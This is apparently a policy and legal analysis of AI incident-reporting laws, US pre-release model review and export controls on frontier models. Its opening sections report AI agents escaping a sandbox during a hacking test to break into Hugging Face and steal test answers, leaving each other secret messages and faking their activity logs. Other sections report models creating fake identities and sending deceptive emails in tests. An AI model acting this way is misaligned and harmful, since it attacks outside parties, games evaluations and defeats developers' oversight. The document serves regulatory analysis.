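OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

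According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face dated the attack to 9–13 July and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI later put the start at 8 July and traced the build-up to May (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after that disclosure (HSF Kramer, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox*, 2026).

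Press accounts agree that the breach triggered no duty under SB 53. They are clearly right about most of the law's categories, since nobody has reported an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage. The law's exclusion covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

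The deception category may therefore apply. Mission Local cites a report in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that stealing test answers does not demonstrate a greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. But the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct.

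If the duty did apply, OpenAI had 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. That gave it until 31 July if it discovered everything on 16 July, though it probably learned about the faked logs later. California keeps such reports confidential, so the public might not know if OpenAI had filed one.

New York and Illinois had no reporting duty in force in July. If New York's rules had applied, a report would have been due by 19 July on the same assumption, or perhaps sooner. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If those signs supported a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had happened, New York's 72-hour reporting period would have started before anyone at OpenAI connected them.

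In Europe, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 21 July if OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on the day of Hugging Face's disclosure. It isn't settled whether the duty applied, because the Act requires reporting only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI has said that an internal research model it never released was mainly responsible (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

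One good reply is that one of the other models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. Another is that the Code commits its signatories, including OpenAI, to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would naturally include testing. This second reply is weaker if OpenAI contests the legal duty itself, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act.

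The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents since its enforcement powers began in August, after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

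OpenAI did file an EU report on a related incident. In the spring, its agents took over a communally edited German website and used it to exchange messages with other agents. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered this. The Commission confirmed the filing but did not give its date, according to PYMNTS, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline. The filing suggests that OpenAI considers some escapes reportable, or at least thinks it safer to report them.

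Data-protection law applies separately. HSF Kramer explains that a personal data breach is still reportable when the attacker is an AI agent with no human behind it. Under the GDPR, an organisation that controls personal data normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That duty would fall first on Hugging Face, the victim. Lutnick's letter binds only Anthropic, so it did not require OpenAI to report the largest known attack by AI agents at the time.

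### Other test incidents

Anthropic disclosed in late July that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In early August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unnamed company's systems and made changes there. Irregular, a testing contractor, had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access by mistake. According to Nolan, Irregular told The Information that this was the same type of error as in Anthropic's case, and stressed that the model had not escaped a sandbox.

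That distinction exposes a weakness in definitions that depend on loss of control, because a model with accidental internet access can attack a stranger without evading anyone's control. The state laws also leave a gap when a contractor is the first to know of an incident. They require the developer to report, but none sets a deadline for the contractor to tell the developer.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute also counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards.

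SB 53's deception category covers only models that deceive their developer, and these models deceived strangers. A government body ran the tests, and neither the American state laws nor the EU's duty for model providers requires an evaluator to report. Lutnick's letter comes closest to covering the case because it names Mythos and sets no minimum level of harm, but whether Anthropic had to report would depend on whether a model can act maliciously.

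### A hypothetical attack on a hospital

Misuse by a person raises different problems. Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns that a criminal has jailbroken its frontier model and used it to build ransomware, which has shut down a hospital in Dublin. The criminal chose the target and directed each step. On 5 March a patient dies because doctors cannot open the medical records, and the developer finds out that day. The hospital restores its systems after a week. The developer has signed the EU Code and sells the model in Europe.

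| Regime | Must the developer report? | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter | Yes if the developer is Anthropic, otherwise no | None set |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure | Only if the disruption is irreversible | 3 March |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Yes | 6 March |
| EU Code, death | Yes | 15 March |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not | 8 March if the death counts as a critical safety incident |
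| California | Probably not | 20 March if the death counts as a critical safety incident |

The state laws probably don't cover this attack because a person directed it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It includes expert help to a human attacker only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even if 60 patients had died, a developer could argue that the attack fell outside the definition because the criminal supervised the model.

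The best argument for a report is that the developer lost control of its model and someone died. None of the categories the three states share defines losing control. A jailbreak defeats the developer's restrictions, but the model then does what its user wants, so it is an unusual case of losing control.

The 24-hour rule also has a gap, because it applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Between 1 and 4 March patients were in obvious danger, but nobody had yet suffered harm, so there was no critical safety incident to report. If the death on 5 March counts as one and other patients are still at risk, the developer has until 6 March to alert the police or another suitable authority.

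Anthropic's promises would work better here, at least on paper. Under them, the company would have to notify officials of a significant jailbreak or misuse pattern whether or not anyone had died. It promised to investigate "quickly" but set no deadline.

The developer might not find out for weeks, because the hospital usually can't tell from the ransomware which model helped write it. The Code's deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the Code asks signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and others to report incidents. The hospital would have its own duties under data-protection law whatever the developer knew.

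### Over-reporting, secrecy and liability

Under a literal reading of Lutnick's letter, officials would receive reports of petty fraud and false alarms. Anthropic's word "significant" should exclude these, but it also lets the company decide what the government hears about. California's threshold keeps the number of reports small by excluding nearly all the incidents that have worried people.

Short deadlines also produce incomplete reports, and the NIST slides warn against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. Hugging Face's public account changed repeatedly. Its first notice, on 16 July, mentioned limited internal datasets and credentials, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A fuller version on 27 July added findings about customers' content, and on 30 July the company corrected its statements about third parties. OpenAI meanwhile disclosed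 that the agent had also accessed accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

The EU's staged reporting is the best way to handle early reports that are incomplete or wrong. A company records what it does not yet know, then has to send updates. California and New York allow developers to amend their reports but don't require it, so a developer could leave an early mistake uncorrected.

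A detailed public report of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so some secrecy is sensible. But California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws even after the developer has fixed the problem. The states' yearly summaries must be anonymised and omit trade secrets. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to hide a company's identity. As KQED notes, the lack of similar disclosures from other developers doesn't show that their models have never escaped.

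Sharing details of an unpatched flaw with the government also carries the risk that an agency might exploit it before it is fixed. The NSA, which helps to shape the clearinghouse, defends American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and an unpatched flaw is useful for both. Section 2(d) directs the clearinghouse towards fixing flaws, but it does not expressly forbid agencies from exploiting them first.

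Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this may not hold in practice. SB 53's reporting section has no similar assurance. Anthropic has a particular reason to hesitate because a report of serious misuse could persuade Lutnick that its safeguards have failed and that he should bring back the export controls. A developer that fears losing its product has an incentive to define malicious activity narrowly.

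Reporting still has substantial benefits. Irregular's account suggests that Anthropic and Meta had the same type of configuration error. Promptly sharing a report of the first case discovered could have led other developers to check their own tests. Reporting to a common authority would also let officials notice such a pattern when each company sees only its own case.

Reporting would have done less to stop the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. OpenAI had the warning signs but failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. According to the NIST slides, a reporting mandate can't replace the ability to respond. A company also can't report an incident on time if it doesn't recognise that one has occurred.

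Outside investigation could help with both problems. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones. Almost everything the public knows about the July breach came from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and cep considers their willingness to disclose it a weak basis for security. cep leaves open whether the AI Office has the mandate and resources to conduct similar investigations.

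## Consulting the government before release

Consultation lets officials examine a model while its developer can still change it, whereas incident reports reach them after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's June promise to work with the government on releases was one of several such arrangements in the United States. Five companies have testing agreements with CAISI, an executive order sets out a voluntary review for the most capable models, and officials have sometimes asked a company to limit a launch. None of these gives the government an express legal power to block a release.

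### CAISI's testing agreements

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company that withheld a model would not have broken the law.

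In May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing before release, further assessment afterwards and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Meta is not among the five companies with agreements, although SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes every major American developer as taking part.

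By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Developers sometimes give it versions with weakened safeguards, SecureWorld reports. Testing such a version shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them. To measure that, CAISI also needs the version the public will use. The June dispute over Fable 5 was about how hard its safeguards were to get past, since everyone already agreed that the underlying model was very good at hacking.

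No reported term of the agreements lets CAISI delay a release. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer that shows CAISI a worrying model is also showing it to the department that took Fable 5 off the market.

Outsiders may now learn less from this testing. Days after the June executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. CAISI can still tell a developer about a problem privately, but other developers, customers and foreign governments would not benefit from its findings.

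### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The administration argued for weeks over how strict its review of new models should be and whether to make it compulsory. The order President Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a test to decide which models the review covers and a framework for carrying it out.

The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that passes a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in section 3, even though CAISI has the most experience testing unreleased models.

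Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October, the government's access could start on 1 September, and the public would get the model some time after 1 October. The order does not limit how long the partners-only stage can last, so public release could come much more than 30 days after the government's access starts.

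A classified threshold also makes planning harder. A developer can check California's computing threshold in advance but may not know whether a model will pass the NSA's test, and it had no chance to comment on the criteria, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. The order partly deals with this by letting developers ask about models they are still building and letting officials share assessments "as appropriate".

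Keeping the test itself secret helps make its results reliable. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, they could end up in training data, and later models might score well because they had seen the answers. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also train a model to do badly on those particular tasks.

The choice of the NSA may deter foreign developers. Ropes & Gray warns that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a developer's home country. Since the NSA also hacks foreign systems, a European developer might reasonably hesitate to give the agency early access to a powerful hacking tool. The developer would also be revealing its trade secrets to a foreign government.

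Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and Lutnick relied on export-control law when he restricted Anthropic's models ten days later. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under section 3(c) if officials pressed it to wait.

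### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline but gave no details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reports that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely partly on memory.

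The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from accounts of the August meetings that people gave to reporters, particularly those in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

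| Subject | What participants described | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | How officials define either term |
| Version submitted | As close as possible to the one the public will get | How much a developer may change after review |
| Security | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model | Who runs the storage |
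| Staff access | Limits on employees' use during the review | How strict the limits are |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the government | Who decides if they disagree |
| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models | Who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |

If this account is right, the framework may be broader than the order. The order's test concerns only hacking, but "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. Without a definition of that phrase, a developer cannot tell whether the framework covers a model with modest hacking skills but strong biology skills.

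The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and it expressly does not restrict them after release. Review before release is arguably most valuable for these models, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. But many of the open models that worry Washington are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to submit them. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist whose analysis of the export controls appears above, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exclusion makes less sense for American open models. By 5 August, officials were considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

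Open-model developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They don't have to go through a review that could delay their products, but some told Nolan that customers might start to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

Officials who review a nearly finished model test something very close to what attackers will use, including its safeguards. But a serious problem in the model's training is expensive to fix at that stage, and a developer with a launch date has a strong incentive to add a filter instead. Reviewing an earlier version would give officials more time to influence the model, though their results might not apply to the final one.

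The limits on staff access could be the most demanding part. Nolan interprets them as applying to the developer's own employees, who might lose access to their best model for up to 30 days. That would be disruptive for a company that uses its models to write code and do research. The limits would reduce the risk of another escape like the one at OpenAI in July, which involved an unreleased model. However, if developers submit models just before launch, their employees could have been using them for months before the limits start.

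Officials have said the document is secret for national security reasons and because it is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, because an attacker gains little from learning that reviews last 30 days or that officials keep access logs. A researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the document.

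Secrecy may also make the framework less effective. Industry sources told Semafor that companies that officials did not brief may decline to take part because they know too little about it. The companies that know the rules are mostly large, and they proposed changes to a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the government to publish the framework.

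### GPT-5.6

OpenAI consulted the government about GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready. It had promised in early June to comply with the executive order, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). It was already discussing the model with officials before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June.

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

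Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Information reported that Altman told employees about the limited release the same day.

OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the first users as a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to The Decoder, Altman had already told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", which would give officials a veto rather than just inform them. The memo is probably more accurate, because OpenAI had more reason to be diplomatic in public.

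Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the model. The same day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations. OpenAI's voluntary arrangement began with far fewer organisations than Anthropic's exemption from a binding order.

The preview covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Terra, which OpenAI described as about as good as the already public GPT-5.5. If the test is how much risk a model adds beyond models already available, it is hard to see why Terra needed the same treatment as Sol, the strongest version. One possible reason is that all three versions got much better at hacking when they had more time to reason.

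OpenAI's own assessment was less alarming than the government's. The company concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy, which covers models that can attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

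OpenAI still objected to the government's role, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" when he announced it on X, and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI accepted the limits because it thought this was the best way to reach general release within weeks.

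CAISI ran further tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer officials' questions, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). On 7 July OpenAI announced that it was widening the preview worldwide and would release all three versions to the public on 9 July. The limited preview had lasted 13 days by then, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

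The source described the outcome as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official described the order's requirements accurately, but the statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's reported wish to see the model approved.

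The government had issued no order against GPT-5.6, so it had nothing to withdraw and no need to write a letter of terms like Anthropic's. OpenAI announced restrictions of its own at the general release. According to IT Brief UK, people in a programme for its most hacking-focused models would need stronger account security, including physical passkeys, and OpenAI was taking further steps to limit access by high-risk organisations and countries. Both measures could help prevent diversion, which was Lutnick's stated concern about Anthropic's models, but it is unclear whether officials asked for them. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) also raised the question of whether OpenAI had changed the models themselves during the review, which OpenAI's announcement did not make clear.

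### Models released since July

Much less is known about later reviews. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking, so it should have been an obvious candidate for review. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and external tests of Astra's safeguards but does not mention a government review. One may still have taken place, since OpenAI has an agreement with CAISI and the August framework is confidential.

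OpenAI itself chose to slow Astra's release to add safety tests after concluding that the model might reach the Critical level, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited group of organisations got Astra first, and OpenAI planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks such as writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promises looser safeguards for vetted defenders in the following weeks. This staged release resembles the approach the government preferred for GPT-5.6, though the partners-only stage was shorter and the model was more dangerous.

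It is unclear whether officials reviewed Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 before release, how long any review took, or whether it changed anything. Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic's promise of early access probably applied to it. Lutnick's approving remark the day after Fable 5.1's release suggests that officials were satisfied with how Anthropic had consulted them, but he did not mention a review.

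The clearest example of the government changing a product is Fable 5's new safety classifier, which Anthropic says it worked closely with the government to train. But that work took place after Fable 5's release and under a binding order. Without published results from pre-release reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether consultation makes models safer or mainly gives officials time to prepare.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

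The Trump administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It had reversed this request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The summary doesn't give the date of the original request or the reason for it.

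The request could have removed one of the most capable outside testers from pre-release testing. The institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch and had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief attempt. If it could examine models only after release, attackers would have access to any weakness as soon as the institute did.

The administration may have wanted to control who saw powerful models early, which would fit its June order against access by foreign nationals. But the models are unlikely to reach China or Russia through a close ally's specialist testers. A request not to cooperate with those testers also seems to conflict with the aim of finding security problems before release.

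The reversal lets American developers share models with the institute but does not oblige them to. Britain can still lose access if a developer loses interest or the US government reverses its policy again. It is unclear whether Britain can be a trusted partner under the August framework. The British government did not respond when asked about this, and the EU declined to comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The reversal came in the same week that the administration's new AI task force told developers to report security incidents. The August framework had not provided for such reporting.

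### What the EU and the states require

The general laws mostly require information about a model, while in American consultation officials receive the model itself. The table compares what officials receive before release under each arrangement and whether they can use it to delay a launch.

| Arrangement | What officials get | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Access to models for testing | None reported |
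| Order 14409 and the August framework | Up to 30 days' access and a say in choosing trusted partners | None in the order |
| US export controls | No routine access | Yes, through a licence requirement |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Early notice that a model exists, then a detailed report by release | No approval stage, but the Commission can restrict a model |
| California, SB 53 | A public report by release, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | None |
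| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A disclosure statement about the company | Only if the developer has no current statement |

Under the EU's two-week notification rule, the AI Office can learn about a model during training, perhaps months before release and earlier than American officials would normally see one under the August framework. But the notice covers the model's size and capabilities and does not give the office access to test it.

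Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also give the AI Office a safety and security report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, the risks the company assessed, the safeguards it chose, any outside evaluation, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can sometimes provide a shorter interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later.

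A company can therefore submit its report on launch day, leaving the AI Office no time to react before customers start using the model. The report is thus more useful for supervision after release than for consultation. The Code also lets companies redact the report where national-security law requires it, so an American developer might have to leave out the NSA's classified assessment of its model.

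The European Commission can demand access to a model and order its recall, powers that go well beyond the United States' voluntary framework. Whether it could stop a launch in advance is less clear, because most duties under the EU AI Act concern models already on the market. Still, a developer that knew the AI Office had serious concerns might postpone its European release rather than risk a recall.

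California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state does not review the report before release, and developers do not have to wait after publishing it to deploy the model.

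The GPT-5.6 preview shows how the definition of deployment could matter. CAISI's access would not have triggered a report, because it was for evaluation. The access given to the 20 or so trusted partners is harder to classify. OpenAI wanted to see whether its safeguards got in their way, but the partners were also customers who could use the models for their own work, so the preview was probably a deployment. The distinction may have made little practical difference, because OpenAI published a detailed safety document on the same day.

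The regular summaries of internal-use risks give California earlier warning than the transparency report does. But the state receives the developer's conclusions rather than the model itself, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a launch based on the summaries.

### Is voluntary review a form of licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system, because officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It says no single step amounts to licensing, but the export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they refused. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits that it openly disliked.

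Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was making a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

The White House replies that the order disclaims any licensing requirement and that companies remain free to release their models. OpenAI also described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). It had started talking to officials about GPT-5.6 before the export controls, so fear of the controls cannot explain all of its cooperation.

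These replies show that a developer can skip consultation without breaking the law, so consultation is not strictly licensing. But they don't show that developers feel free to refuse. OpenAI seems to have been happy to show officials its model in their early talks. It did not want the additional limit on customers, and by then the government had shown that it could shut down a competitor's product in 90 minutes.

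Consultation can also become compulsory without any threat. Ropes & Gray points out that voluntary frameworks often become an expected standard of care once most of an industry has joined. A developer that stayed out could have to justify that choice to customers, or to a court if its model later caused harm. This pressure is common in other industries and easier to defend than the threat of export controls, because it does not depend on officials' goodwill.

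The present system gives developers less security than a licence normally would. The government had reportedly tested Fable 5 and approved its release, but it restricted the model three days after launch. A developer can therefore wait for officials to finish their tests and still have no assurance that they won't restrict the model later. The August framework may address this, but the reported details include no such protection.

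The informal approach has advantages. Officials had a process running within weeks of the order, and GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks after its preview began. A licensing law might have taken years to pass and could have required tests that soon became outdated. Officials can also drop an informal arrangement more easily than a statutory one if it proves unnecessary.

The greater danger is favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company's model while approving a competitor's. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to unreviewed discretion, which published criteria would reduce even if the review stayed voluntary.

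The best evidence that the review is voluntary would be a case in which a developer declined it, released a covered model and faced no retaliation. The public might not recognise such a case, because the threshold for coverage is classified and participation is confidential.

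## Whether US law allows the restriction and its terms

If Anthropic breaks its three commitments, Lutnick can bring back the licence requirement. But if the Commerce Department had no power to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could challenge a second order in court and might well win. No judge has decided whether the department had that power, because the customer that sued over the order dropped its case once the controls ended.

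### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal authorities on 12 June. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), lets the Commerce Secretary control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues under ECRA, lets BIS require a licence for exports that might reach certain countries' military-intelligence services.

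The emerging-technology power expressly allows the Secretary to require a licence by informing one company. But it covers only technology that the government has identified as emerging or foundational. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, several agencies take part in that identification, which must include a notice and comment period. An export-control expert told Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that Commerce had never used this power before.

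Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that is-informed letters do not need interagency review. That may be true of most such letters, but it does not explain how Commerce identified the two models as emerging technology. The text of the law favours the critics, because it allows "interim controls" only on technology that has gone through the identification process. The government could reply that such controls would be of little use if officials had to finish a public consultation before acting in an emergency. An earlier identification of a broader category of AI might meet the requirement, but Mayer Brown mentions none in its account of the letter.

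The military-intelligence rule requires no such process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets BIS act if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The rule covers intelligence organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian intelligence agencies fall under a different section, so if officials were mainly worried about a civilian agency, they cited the wrong rule.

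BIS reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial. Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply, according to News Times, but in practice the licence requirement was close to a ban. Applicants must also tell BIS everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user, which makes little sense for an ordinary customer, such as a student in France.

The government needs only one valid ground, but that ground must support the whole order. The emerging-technology power is not limited to listed countries, but it requires the identification process. The military-intelligence rule does not require that process, but it applies only to particular countries. Both also apply only if Anthropic was exporting something the rules cover.

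### Is a model a covered item?

Export law has long covered intangible things. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's case that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability (one with civilian and military uses) that export controls exist to govern. On this view, officials should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

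Export controls apply most easily to a model's weights. Rozenshtein considers the weights the technology itself, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who work with them directly, but not ordinary users.

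Lutnick restricted the models themselves. Mayer Brown says this may be the first time Commerce has treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" ("required" in the EAR) for developing, producing or using another item. Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before AI models like these existed.

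The government's best answer is probably that the models can help build cyberattack software, and the rules already control some of that software. Anthropic's comparison with other models would then matter legally as well as technically, because if Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws, it is harder to call Fable 5 necessary for exploiting them. Mythos 5, however, can do much more than Amazon's report showed.

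Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argued that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted AI models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the military-intelligence rule applies to "any item subject to the EAR", including items not on the control list.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner. The definition also includes deemed exports, but only of technology or source code. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing.

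If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's computers send back text, but not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

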